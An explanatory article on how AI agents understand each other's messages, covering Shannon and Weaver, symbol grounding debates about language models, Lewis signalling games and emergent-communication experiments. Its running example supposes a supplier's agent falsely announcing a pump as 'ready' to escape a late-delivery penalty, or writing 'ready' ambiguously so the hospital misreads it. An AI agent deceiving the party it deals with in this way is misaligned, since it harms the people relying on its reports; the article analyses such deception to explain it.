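# Grounding, ambiguity and deception in communication between AI agents

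## What it takes to understand a message

Communication between AI agents is the exchange of messages by programs that act for people or organisations. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that perceives its environment, makes decisions and acts to pursue a set objective. One agent (the sender) produces a message and another (the receiver) interprets it. A message can arrive intact and still fail because the receiver attaches a different meaning to the words, thinks of the wrong object, mistakes a request for a report, or believes something the sender knows to be false.

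A supplier's agent might write to a hospital's purchasing agent, "The pump for ward 3 is ready." The sentence is grammatical and in plain English, but acting on it could still go badly for the hospital in several ways.

### Why agents write to each other in ordinary language

Many agents now run on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on vast amounts of text to generate text. An LLM agent starts with a goal stated in plain words. In the typical workflow that *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) describes, the agent then reasons by generating text, breaks the goal into subtasks and makes a plan.

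These models read and write text, so text is also the easiest thing for them to send each other. In *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) add that using text keeps interfaces simple and lets people read the exchange, debug it and step in. Agent languages from the 1990s fixed the meaning of each type of message in advance, but Yuan and colleagues judge that the hand-built vocabularies of these languages were too brittle for open-ended work.

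Ordinary language is also ambiguous. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of an agent that is asked for a temperature in Fahrenheit but whose tool returns Celsius. The exchange works only if the model treats both as units of temperature. Zhou and colleagues object, more basically, that many different internal states of a model map onto the same sentence, because a state is a point in a space of very many dimensions and a sentence is a string from a finite vocabulary. The receiver therefore cannot work out which state the sender was in. Some researchers have agents pass internal states directly instead of sentences, which *Beyond tokens* (2026) calls latent communication.

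The objection proves that something gets lost, but a receiver seldom needs the sender's whole internal state, only what bears on its decision. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026), one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type the customer received. If the types are independent and equally likely, and the agents exchange only their estimates that the two match, each correctly reports 50% and neither learns anything. They lose one full bit, which is all the information needed to tell whether the types match. If they had exchanged the connectors' names, they would have lost nothing. In a richer version of the task, pooling probability estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the underlying specifications gave it in all 60. The loss came from the choice of what to send, since ordinary language can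 convey a connector's name.

### Transmission and understanding

The usual distinction between delivering a message and understanding it dates from the 1940s. Shannon and Weaver (1949), in *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, combined a mathematical paper by Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, with an introductory essay by Warren Weaver, a science administrator. Weaver distinguished three levels of problem. The technical problem is how accurately the symbols travel. The semantic problem is how precisely they convey the intended meaning. The effectiveness problem is whether that meaning affects the receiver's conduct as the sender wished. In the pump example, the three problems are whether the letters arrive, whether the hospital's agent understands what they mean, and whether it then does what the supplier's agent intended.

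Shannon's mathematics deals with the first level. His measure of information depends on how many messages the sender could have chosen. A choice among N equally likely messages amounts to log₂ N bits. Weaver gives the example of a source with two possible messages, the King James Bible and the word "Yes". A single 0 or 1 is enough to identify the chosen text, so the choice amounts to one bit, however much or little the text means. A supplier's agent that can send only "ready" or "delayed", each equally likely, also conveys one bit. It would still convey one bit if the receiving agent understood "ready" differently, or if the sender were lying.

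Shannon also measured what noise does. His equivocation, written H(X|Y), is the uncertainty that remains about the transmitted signal X once the receiver has the received signal Y. When it is zero, the receiver can reconstruct the signal exactly. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, explains why this does not settle the meaning. Shannon assumed coding rules that both ends know and that stay fixed. Communicating parties interpret signals through private models of the world, which can drift apart without either of them noticing. Abbaschian writes M for the meaning the sender intended and M′ for the one the receiver reconstructs, and counts a misunderstanding whenever

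d(M, M′) ≥ τ,

where d is the distance between the two meanings and τ is a threshold. Consequences fix the threshold: a difference counts if it would lead the receiver to a different action, commitment or conclusion. Abbaschian does not specify d or τ any further, so the formula works as a definition and cannot yet measure anything.

Weaver doubted that the levels could be kept fully apart. He suggested that an audience has a capacity, as a channel does, and that overcrowding it produces error and confusion. An experiment by Chu and Shen fits this idea rather well. They sent the model Qwen3.5-27B a complete table of 1,024 entries in compact code, together with the entry to look up. The model received the whole table but answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly. It got all 25 right, with a quarter of the message budget, when the agent that needed the entry asked for it first and the other sent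 only that entry. It also got all 25 right from the full table when allowed eight times as much reasoning, which shows that the earlier errors came from too little reasoning by the receiver and not from information lost in the channel.

Current software for connecting agents handles delivery and format best. Yuan and colleagues surveyed 18 agent protocols, the rules by which agents exchange messages, and found limited support for clarifying a message or verifying that both sides interpret it the same way.

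### Five ways for the pump message to fail

Even if the supplier's message arrives exactly as sent, the two agents may mean different things by "ready". The supplier's agent may use the word for a pump that has passed its factory test and sits boxed on a shelf, while the hospital's agent uses it for a pump that a nurse can connect to a patient. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson et al., 2026) describes the same problem with an instruction to flag "high-risk" cases. One agent flags any concern, the other flags only severe ones, and both believe they are enforcing the same policy.

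Or suppose ward 3 has two pumps on order, one for infusions and one for feeding. The agents agree on what "ready" means, but the supplier's agent is referring to the infusion pump and the hospital's agent books a technician for the feeding pump. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a human travel agent who hears "Book a flight to Springfield" and asks which Springfield.

The hospital's agent may also know which pump the message is about and what state it is in, but not know what to do about it. The message could be a report, a request to collect the pump, or a request for payment if the contract makes payment due when the pump is ready. Abbaschian imagines a more serious case, in which a defence ministry's AI assistant mistakes a query for a directive because the two look almost identical in official correspondence.

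Suppose the hospital's agent gets all of this right. The supplier's agent has no sign that it did, so it holds the pump back to be safe. The hospital's agent cannot tell whether the supplier is expecting a van, so it waits. The agents understand each other, but neither can rely on it. Asking helps less than one might hope, because, as Weaver observed, a person who answers "Do you now understand me?" with "Certainly, I do" may have misunderstood the question.

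In the last case, the pump is not ready and the supplier's agent knows it. Perhaps late delivery carries a penalty, and the delay stops being counted once the message is sent. The hospital's agent understands every word exactly as the sender intended, and sends a van to collect a pump that isn't ready.

### Conditions for mutual understanding

Each of these cases breaks one thing and can leave the rest intact. Together they give the conditions under which the hospital's agent understands the message and has good reason to believe it:

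- Same content: both agents apply the words, here "ready", by the same standard.
- Same referent: both have the same pump in mind.
- Same force: both take the message to be the same kind of act, such as a report or a request.
- Knowledge of the match: each agent knows that content, referent and force agree, and knows that the other knows it. (If this continues without end, the match is common knowledge.)
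- Warranted belief in sincerity: the receiver has good reason to think that the sender believes what it asserts and intends what it promises.

It helps to treat the referent separately from the content, even though a sentence about a different pump makes a different claim, because misunderstandings about each need different remedies. An order number can identify the pump, but the agents still need a shared definition of "ready". No match has to be perfect; by Abbaschian's test, it is enough that the remaining differences would not change what the hospital does or concludes. A sincere message can still be false, as when an honest agent with an out-of-date stock list announces a pump that does not exist.

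Deception differs from the other obstacles because a lie succeeds only if the receiver understands it. Suppose the supplier's agent wants the hospital to believe, falsely, that the infusion pump is ready. If the hospital's agent thinks the message is about the feeding pump, it won't form the intended false belief. Abbaschian therefore excludes deception from the definition of misunderstanding, unless the listener also misreads the deceptive intent.

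Better communication therefore does not prevent lying. When the hospital's agent asks which pump the message is about, a lying agent can supply the correct order number, define "ready" clearly and confirm that it is asking for payment. The hospital then understands the message precisely but still believes something false. An agent can also deceive by causing a misunderstanding, as when it writes "ready", means "boxed" and counts on the hospital to read "usable". A clarifying question helps with this kind of deliberate ambiguity because the agent must then admit the truth, lie outright or visibly avoid the question.

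### Common interest and mixed motives

How much the receiver has to worry about sincerity depends largely on what the sender stands to gain. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda for machines that cooperate, sorts situations by how the agents' payoffs move together. Under pure common interest, whatever benefits one agent benefits the others, while under pure conflict, one agent's gain is always another's loss. In mixed-motive situations, the agents' aims partly agree and partly clash. Dafoe and colleagues think pure conflict is rare. If two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

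Two of their examples show what talk can achieve. In the Stag Hunt, each player hunts stag or hare. Both receive 1 if both hunt stag, a player who hunts stag alone receives −1.2, and a player who hunts hare receives 0 whatever the other does. A player who expects the other to hunt stag with probability p should therefore hunt stag only if p − 1.2(1 − p) > 0, which means p above 6/11, or about 55%. If one player announces "stag" and the other believes it, the other will hunt stag. Stag is then the announcer's best choice too, so the announcement needs no enforcement.

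The players' interests are less aligned in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver receives 0.5 and the other receives 1.5. Both receive 1 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. Each driver wants the other to believe "I am going straight", whatever it actually intends, so the other has little reason to listen. Economists call messages cheap talk when they are free to send, bind no one and cannot be checked on receipt. Players with conflicting incentives may ignore such messages.

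The hospital and the supplier have mixed motives. Both want a working pump on the ward, but if payment is due when the pump is ready, the supplier gains by declaring it ready early. Agents have already bargained over real goods under such conditions. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, which ran for a week in December 2025, agents based on its model Claude bought and sold belongings for employees in the company's San Francisco office and struck 186 deals. Although the buyers' and sellers' agents ran on the same family of models, they served people who wanted different prices.

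Dafoe and colleagues divide the communication problem into four parts:

- Common ground is the background that the parties presume they share, including a vocabulary. How much of it is worth building depends on the use. Scuba divers manage with a few hand signs of exact meaning, while American Sign Language is as open-ended and ambiguous as speech.
- Bandwidth and latency are how much a channel carries and how long it takes. A signal needs between three and 23 minutes to reach Mars, so engineers send the rover there high-level guidance and leave it to find its own way.
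- Teaching is the passing on of a skill, or even of a better way to communicate. It is hard to learn because a teacher finds out how well it taught only after the student has learned.
- Mixed motives bring the incentive to deceive and the risk of being deceived. The remedies they discuss include signals too costly to fake, rules that make honesty pay, and cryptography.

For the pump message, the heading of common ground has to cover content, referent, force and the agents' knowledge that they agree on all three. That is a lot for one heading, since agents that share a vocabulary can still mistake a request for a report. Dafoe and colleagues also expected that people would find the common ground between machines hard to interpret. That has mostly not been the case for LLM agents so far. *Learning to Communicate* (2026) describes natural language as the interface in most multi-agent LLM systems.

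Agents that share a goal have no motive to lie to each other, but they can still misunderstand each other. In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) gave pairs of agents puzzles in which both had the same goal but saw different things or had different tools. The agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and solved 60.5% of 400 puzzles. They did worst, at 34%, when one agent had to describe a row of abstract figures so that the other could reproduce it. Instructions aimed at the most common failures raised the overall rate to 70.5%. Some failures came from misreading an image, so not every unsolved puzzle reflects a misunderstanding between the agents. Newer models may well do better.

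*CollabSim* (2026) compared how far LLM agents agreed on the state of a shared task, on what the partner intended, and on their own plans. In three of four tasks, they agreed most about the state of the task and least about the partner's intentions. The gap between these two was modest (0.056) in a task where each agent held private information, and almost zero (0.004) in a trading game where both players could see the few moves available.

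## Symbol grounding: how a word comes to be about something

Two agents can apply "ready" by the same standard only if the word is about something for each of them. Symbol grounding is the tie between a symbol and the thing or property in the world that it is about. When a storekeeper says that a pump is ready, the tie is easy to identify because she can walk to the shelf and check. It is harder to identify when the speaker is a program that has only handled text.

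### Why definitions are not enough

The classic statement of the problem comes from the psychologist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). His target was the theory that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by explicit rules, as conventional AI programs did at the time. The argument has four steps:

1. A symbol system works on the shapes of its symbols alone. If a programmer replaced "ready" with "xq7" throughout an ordering program, the program would run exactly as before.
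2. People can read a systematic meaning into the symbols, but they can do that with the words in a book too. In both cases the meaning depends on the reader.
3. Looking up a symbol's definition leads only to more symbols, which need definitions in turn.
4. If the symbols are to mean anything to the system itself, at least some of them must therefore get their meaning from something other than symbols.

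Harnad's claim about readers draws on the Chinese room, a thought experiment the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with rulebooks that tell him which Chinese characters to send out in response to those that come in. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. A computer that follows the same rules does nothing more than he does, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

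Harnad illustrates the problem with someone trying to learn Chinese from nothing but a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each unknown word is defined by other unknown words, so the search goes in circles. Someone who already speaks another language might just manage it by drawing on that language and on experience of the world, as cryptologists have done in deciphering ancient scripts. Harnad thinks that nobody could learn a first language this way, and a purely symbolic program is in the same position as the first-language learner.

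Harnad argues that the hard part of connecting symbols to the world through a camera is picking out, from what the camera records, the objects that each symbol refers to. His solution therefore starts with iconic representations, which are internal copies of what reaches the senses, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina. These let a system discriminate, or judge whether two inputs are the same and how much they differ. To identify an animal as a horse, the system also needs categorical representations, which keep only the features that reliably separate horses from mules, donkeys and anything else it might confuse with them. Harnad suggests that a neural network could learn these features from examples and feedback.

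Once a system has grounded a few names in this way, it can learn others from definitions. A system that can recognise horses and stripes, for example, could identify its first zebra after being told only that a zebra is a horse with stripes.

### The octopus and the bear

Language models revived the worry because they learned from text. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (the letters stand for "natural language understanding"), define meaning as a relation

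M ⊆ E × I,

a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is something that a speaker might intend to communicate with it. To understand an expression is to recover i from e. A model that learns only by predicting text sees a great many expressions but never the intentions behind them. Bender and Koller argue that it therefore has too little evidence to learn the relation.

Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, on separate desert islands, who exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns to predict B's replies from statistical patterns, then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that. Then a bear attacks A, who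 has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail here because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when they gave it a similar plea.

This was a poor forecast of what models would be able to do. In *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, Gubelmann (2024) adds two more islanders, who are experts at fending off bears with sticks and talk about nothing else. An octopus that had listened to them long enough could give A good advice without ever having seen a stick. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out that LLMs often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. But a narrower claim still holds, which is that the octopus, if shown a coconut and a mango, couldn't tell which one the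 word "coconut" refers to. By the same reasoning, an LLM could write a flawless delivery notice although nothing ties its word "pump" to pumps.

### Meaning without reference

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, deny that a word gets its meaning from what it refers to. "Justice" is meaningful, but there is no object that it names. Even "postage stamp" is less concrete than it looks, because a country could issue stamps that were made of clear glass, larger than a house, or stored only as online records, and people would still call them stamps. Roughly, a stamp is whatever one pays for and attaches to a letter so that the post office delivers it. On this view, called conceptual role theory, a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, in this case payment, letters and delivery. Text contains evidence about these relations because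 people who had the concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compare inferring the relations from text to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon.

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept such an account for words like "and", whose meaning arguably consists entirely of the inferences they allow, but not for words about things in the world. The pump message gives some reason to agree with them. For both supplier and hospital, a ready pump can leave the warehouse, a delayed pump can't, and payment is due once the pump is ready. These relations hold whether "ready" means assembled or certified. A richer set of relations might separate the two meanings, and Piantadosi and Hill count reference as an optional part of a concept's role, relevant to only some concepts. Reference is certainly relevant to "ready", since the hospital has to put an actual pump on a ward.

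Perhaps an agent can refer to things through other people's contact with them. Most people can talk about the Andromeda galaxy without having observed it, because they belong to a community in which the name has a history of use. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, Mandelkern and Linzen argue that LLMs may inherit reference in a similar way from the community whose texts they learned from. On this view, not every speaker needs its own perceptual link to the thing it refers to. The argument works best for names like "Andromeda", which everyone uses for the same object. People have used "ready" with many different standards in mind, and that history doesn't determine which standard a particular supplier's stock system applies.

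### The vector grounding problem

An LLM does not store words as symbols of the kind Harnad had in mind. It converts each piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. Coelho Mollo and Millière, who are philosophers, think that the old worry carries over, because relating vectors only to other vectors is no better than relating symbols only to other symbols. They call this the vector grounding problem. Part of the confusion about it, they say, comes from running together five things that researchers call grounding:

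- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it is about.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to perceptions and movements, as when "football" is linked to the sight of a pitch and the feel of kicking.
- Relational grounding connects it to other words, as "bachelor" is connected to "unmarried".
- Communicative grounding is the work that speakers do together to establish common ground.
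- Epistemic grounding connects it to a store of information, such as a database.

In their view, only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds connect representations to other representations. The same objection applies to Harnad's remedy, since linking the word "horse" to an image of a horse doesn't explain what makes the image about horses. Harnad had said that the link between the image and the animal is simply causal, running from the animal to the retina to the changes that experience leaves behind.

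Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that causes matter but add a second condition. An internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing and selection or learning has given it the function of doing so. Smoke carries information about fire, but it doesn't have that function, so it can't misrepresent fire. A brain cell that detects edges can fire in error, because evolution favoured such cells for detecting edges.

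LLMs meet the causal condition indirectly, through the people who wrote their training text. Most people's thoughts about enriched uranium depend on a similar chain of testimony. The condition about function is harder to meet, because predicting the next piece of text is a task within language. Coelho Mollo and Millière offer two arguments that LLMs can still meet it. One concerns later training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people judge to be better. If the judges prefer accurate answers, this training favours internal states that track the facts.

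Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more cautiously, that learning to predict can sometimes be enough for grounding. Othello-GPT, a model that learned only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello, developed an internal record of the board. When researchers altered that record so that one of the opponent's tiles became the player's own, the predicted moves changed to match. Ordinary text is much less orderly than a game, so Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this to happen only in limited domains. On both arguments, a system that learns only from text can still have some connection to things outside text.

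Critics have concentrated on the human judges. Grindrod found it odd that a relatively marginal stage of training should determine whether a model's words have meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a stage can add little to a model's abilities and still change what counts as success for it. Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, contrasts the LLM with a frog. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so the frog's fly detector was shaped by real flies, whereas an LLM is shaped by human raters, and any contact with the world belongs to the raters. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise concludes that LLMs get around the grounding problem by working on material that people have already grounded.

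This objection is weaker against an agent whose training depends on results. If developers penalised an agent whenever its van came back empty, the real state of the pump would shape its training, much as flies shaped the frog's evolution. That would not satisfy Cojocariu, who holds that grounding also requires an organism's own experience.

The theory is also of limited use to the hospital, because whether an agent's words have a meaning of their own in the theory's sense is a separate question from whether another agent can safely act on them. Suppose a random process happened to produce a model with exactly the same parameters as a trained one. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the copy would lack grounding, because it has no history. But it would produce the same messages as the original in every situation, so a hospital could rely on them to the same degree.

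### Whether the problem arises at all

Gubelmann thinks researchers can stop worrying about symbol grounding in LLMs. The problem arose for the theory that the mind runs on an inner language of symbols. LLMs are statistical networks, and he sees no reason to posit such a language in them, so they contain no symbols that need grounding. As for the words LLMs produce, he rejects the assumption that a word means something only if it maps onto an object. He argues that words have meaning because a community uses them according to shared norms, which is why English speakers can use "this is a dog", but not "tkr br drkg", to make a claim about an animal. A model can infer these norms from the patterns they leave in text.

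Coelho Mollo and Millière would say that vectors need a tie to the world as much as symbols do. Gubelmann concedes that his argument would need re-examining if researchers found good reasons to posit an inner language in LLMs. He found none in 2024, partly because LLMs were poor at systematic deduction, but they have become far better at it since. His account of meaning is harder to dismiss, but it leaves a related difficulty. If a community's norms fix what "ready" means, a pump factory and a hospital may well be two communities whose norms give the word different meanings.

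### Looking for grounding inside models

*Agentic Large Language Models* reports a 2022 survey in which about half of researchers in natural language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The paper also describes Pavlick's proposal to settle the question by examining what models represent internally.

In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on transcripts of talk with children, which include notes on what was happening in the scene. Each word had two codes, one for scene notes and one for speech. To the model, "book" in a scene note and "book" in speech were at first as unrelated as "book" and "train", so it had to learn any connection between them.

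The researchers then tested 100 nouns. A typical test described a child asking for a new book and continued with the child's words "I love this". They measured the surprisal of "book" as the next spoken word, which is −log P, where P is the probability that the model gives the word. They compared this with scenes in which another noun, such as "toy", took the place of the book. The average difference is what they call the grounding information gain:

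G = E[log (P(word | matching scene) / P(word | mismatched scene))].

A positive G means the matching scene makes the spoken word easier to predict. During training, G grew in transformers, the design behind most LLMs, and in Mamba-2, a newer design, but hardly grew in LSTMs, an older kind of network. Simple memory for which codes occur together could not fully explain the gain, because its correlation with G weakened later in training while G kept rising.

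Wu and colleagues also looked for the parts of the model responsible. Transformers contain attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another. In a 12-layer model, some heads in the middle layers carried information from the word in the scene note to the point where the model predicts the spoken word. Late in training, switching off these heads (about seven on average) raised surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads barely changed it (4.76). In a version with photographs in place of scene notes, switching off the relevant heads raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, compared with 8.11 for random heads.

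This is good evidence that the models use the scene to choose the word. In the text version, however, the scene also consists of symbols, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can be read as a study of how models bind symbols to one another. The version with photographs is closer to Harnad's remedy, but it does not answer Coelho Mollo and Millière's question, because linking words to image data is what they call sensorimotor grounding.

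Colour offers a different test, because scientists have mapped how similar colours look to people. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compared such a map with how models trained only on text represent colours internally. The models arranged colours in similar ways across languages, but this shared structure emerged without perceptual grounding. Representations can therefore agree with each other without matching what people see, so agreement is not a reliable sign of grounding. Earlier results were mixed. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) cites a 2021 study that found a match between colour words in language models and human perception, and a later study in which text-only models did worse on the sensory and motor features of words than on abstract ones.

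### One word, two standards

Two agents can also each ground the same word firmly, but in different things. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that speakers may ground the same expression differently because they differ in perception, knowledge and concepts. Robotics researchers have treated the sharing of symbols as a separate topic. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) describes Cangelosi's work on how robots might come to share symbols through social interaction.

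Suppose that the supplier's agent takes its word "ready" from a production system, which marks a pump as ready once a technician has assembled it. The hospital's agent takes the word from an equipment register, which marks a pump as ready once an inspector has certified it. Among 100 imaginary pumps, the two agents might use the word like this:

| State of the pump | Number of pumps | Supplier's agent | Hospital's agent |
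|---|---|---|---|
| Assembled and certified | 60 | ready | ready |
| Assembled, not certified | 25 | ready | not ready |
| Not assembled | 15 | not ready | not ready |

An examiner who tests the supplier's agent against the production system will find 100 correct answers out of 100, and a second examiner who tests the hospital's agent against the register will find the same. Both agents would also do well on Harnad's proposed behavioural test of whether a system can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. A test like that of Wu and colleagues could show a positive gain for each agent, because the right state of the pump would make "ready" easier to predict in both.

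Each of these tests compares one agent's use of a word with one standard. The mismatch is between the two standards, so neither examiner can find it without looking at the other agent. Of the 85 pumps that the supplier's agent announces as ready, 25 (about 29%) are not ready by the hospital's standard.

Running both agents on the same LLM would not prevent this, because the difference comes from the records they consult. It can happen whether or not LLMs have grounding of their own. If they have none, the people who keep the records supply it, and those people use "ready" differently.

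Testing the agents together can show that their standards differ only if the test includes pumps on which the standards diverge. If a share q of all pumps is of this kind, and the examiner picks n at random from a large stock, the chance of seeing no disagreement is about (1 − q)ⁿ. For ten pumps, that chance is about 6% if q is 25%, but about 82% if inspectors work quickly and only 2% of pumps are waiting for a certificate. In the second case, two agents could trade successfully for a long time before they disagreed about an uncertified pump.

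The agents could ask each other for definitions, but these can lead only to more words, as in the Chinese-Chinese dictionary. The supplier's agent might explain that a ready pump has passed its final check, and the hospital's agent would agree, even though one meant the technician's check and the other the inspector's. Further definitions help only when they reach something both agents connect to the same fact, such as a certificate number that both can look up in the same register.

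## How two agents come to use signals in the same way

Two agents can use a shared register to settle what "ready" means, but they need some signals in common before they can agree to consult it. The philosopher Bertrand Russell raised the general problem when he doubted that "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" had met to name the cow and the wolf.

Another philosopher, David Lewis, argued in 1969 that a shared language needs no such meeting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), he saw a convention as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem, where people can act together for mutual benefit in more than one way. For example, American drivers keep right because other drivers do, but keeping left would have worked as well.

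Lewis also required common knowledge that everyone conforms. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore reject this condition. Tyler Burge objects to another condition, that people must know an alternative exists. He argues that an isolated society might believe its language is the only possible one and still speak by convention. Artificial agents give some support to these critics, because very simple programs can arrive at a shared code without representing each other's knowledge.

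### Lewis's signalling game

Lewis's model has a sender, a receiver and three sets: states, signals and acts. The signals have no meaning at the start. The sender observes the state and chooses a signal. The receiver observes only the signal and chooses an act. Each state has one right act, and both players receive 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 otherwise, so they have no reason to mislead each other.

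Suppose that the supplier's agent can light either a blue or a yellow lamp at the hospital, and that the pump is equally likely to be ready or delayed. The hospital's agent should send a van if the pump is ready and wait if it is delayed. There are two perfect conventions, and the average payoff depends on whether both agents follow the same one:

| | Receiver takes blue to mean "ready" | Receiver takes blue to mean "delayed" |
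|---|---|---|
| Sender lights blue for "ready" | 1 | 0 |
| Sender lights blue for "delayed" | 0 | 1 |

A mismatched pair does worse than a pair that doesn't communicate, since a hospital that ignored the lamps and always sent a van would be right half the time.

With n equally likely states and n signals, there are n! conventions that work perfectly when both agents share them, one for each way of pairing states with signals. If two agents each choose one of these conventions independently and at random, the sender's signal for a given state is equally likely to stand for any of the n states in the receiver's code. They therefore succeed 1/n of the time on average, which is no better than guessing. With ten states, there are 3,628,800 such conventions, and the agents succeed one time in ten on average.

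### Learning a code from reward

Agents can overcome this by playing repeatedly. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes the learning process with urns. The sender has an urn for each state, filled with balls that stand for signals, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, filled with balls that stand for acts. The sender draws a ball at random from the urn for the current state and sends that signal. The receiver then draws a ball at random from the urn for that signal and performs that act. If they succeed, each puts its ball back and adds another of the same kind.

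With one ball of each kind in every urn, the lamp players succeed 50% of the time. Suppose their first success comes when a blue lamp is used to signal a ready pump. The chance of success then rises to 61% for ready pumps and falls to 42% for delayed ones, which makes it 51.4% overall. This slight advantage for one pairing tends to reinforce itself. In 2009, Argiento and colleagues proved that the two-state game always ends in a perfect code, though which code is a matter of chance.

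In larger games, agents can get stuck with an imperfect code. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, proved that the expected payoff tends to rise as the agents learn, but that they may end up with several signals for one state (synonyms) or one signal for several states (a bottleneck). Philosophers call a code with a bottleneck partial pooling.

Suppose a pump can be ready, delayed or cancelled, and the supplier has a blue, a yellow and a white lamp. It lights blue for both "ready" and "delayed", and either yellow or white for "cancelled". The hospital can only guess when it sees blue, so the pair succeeds two times in three. Neither agent can improve this rate alone. If the supplier switches to white for "delayed", the hospital still takes white to mean "cancelled". If the hospital starts to take white as "delayed", it is wrong whenever the supplier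 lights white for a cancelled order. In general, if the states and signals fall into d separate groups, the success rate is d/n, where n is the number of states. Here d is two, because blue is grouped with "ready" and "delayed", and yellow and white are grouped with "cancelled".

People have similar trouble. *David Lewis in the Lab* (2015) reports that small groups quickly developed conventions in the simplest game, but were less likely to do so when the game had more than two states or some states were more common than others. When some states are more common, there is less incentive to learn the signals. If nine pumps in ten are ready, a hospital that ignores the lamps and always sends a van is already right 90% of the time.

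### A shared code without shared concepts

Researchers who study emergent communication run Lewis's game as an experiment. They give neural networks a channel and a common reward, then examine the code the networks develop. In the late 2010s they began to use real photographs, which raised the hope that agents would invent words for the things in the pictures.

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, tested this with a game devised by Lazaridou and colleagues. The sender and the receiver saw the same two pictures, drawn from 463 concepts such as beaver and bayonet. The sender knew which picture was the target and sent one of 100 symbols, and the receiver had to pick out the target. Of 100 training runs, 96 succeeded. In a harder version, the agents saw different pictures of the same two concepts (the sender might see one beaver and the receiver another), and only 19 of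 100 runs succeeded.

Bouchacourt and Baroni then measured how similar each agent's internal representations were for every pair of pictures, and correlated the two agents' similarities. In the successful runs of the easier game, the correlation between sender and receiver was 0.98. Each agent's similarities had a correlation of only 0.33 with those in the input, which came from a vision network trained to recognise objects. In the sender's representations, two pictures of avocados that were very similar in the input (0.82) had become dissimilar (−0.27), while pictures of a cabin and a telephone had become nearly identical (0.94).

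The most informative test replaced the pictures with random noise. Agents from the easier game identified the target 95% of the time and agents from the harder game 87%, compared with 50% for guessing. The second group had scored only 83% on new pictures in their own game. When the researchers made the other noise image the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of cases. The symbols apparently stood for some low-level difference between the two images, such as which had more of a certain texture, rather than for the objects pictured, such as beavers or bayonets.

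*Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) notes that the vision network usually stays fixed in such studies, so they show how a code relates to the network's output but not how agents might learn to see differently. Even so, the noise test shows that success at a task is poor evidence that two agents share the concepts a person would use for it. For example, a supplier and a hospital could coordinate perfectly on a signal that tracked the size of the order, as long as the large orders happened to be the ones that were ready.

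### Messages that change nothing

A sender's messages can also carry accurate information that the receiver never uses. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, in which an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does, from positive listening, in which messages change the behaviour of the agent that receives them. Most measures in use at the time detected only positive signalling.

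Their agents played games in which each chose one of two, four or eight acts. The payoffs changed at random every round, both agents could see them, and the agents' interests only partly agreed. Before acting, each sent the other a message. Lowe and colleagues measured how much an agent's message m revealed about its own next act a:

SC = Σ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))].

This quantity, called speaker consistency, is zero when the message carries no information about the act. In the two-act games it was 0.202, and one agent seemed to announce clearly what it would do. The researchers then trained new agents and replaced their messages with random ones before delivery. Speaker consistency was still 0.198, even though no agent received what another had sent.

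The researchers also tested the original agents by changing the message, which made practically no difference to the receiver in 89.3% of two-act games, 97.9% of four-act games and 99.9% of eight-act games. The messages had seemed to announce the sender's act because each agent used the same internal layers to choose both, which made them correlated. When the researchers used a separate network for each choice, speaker consistency dropped to 0.028. The receivers also had little need for the messages, since they could predict the other agent's act about as well from the payoffs.

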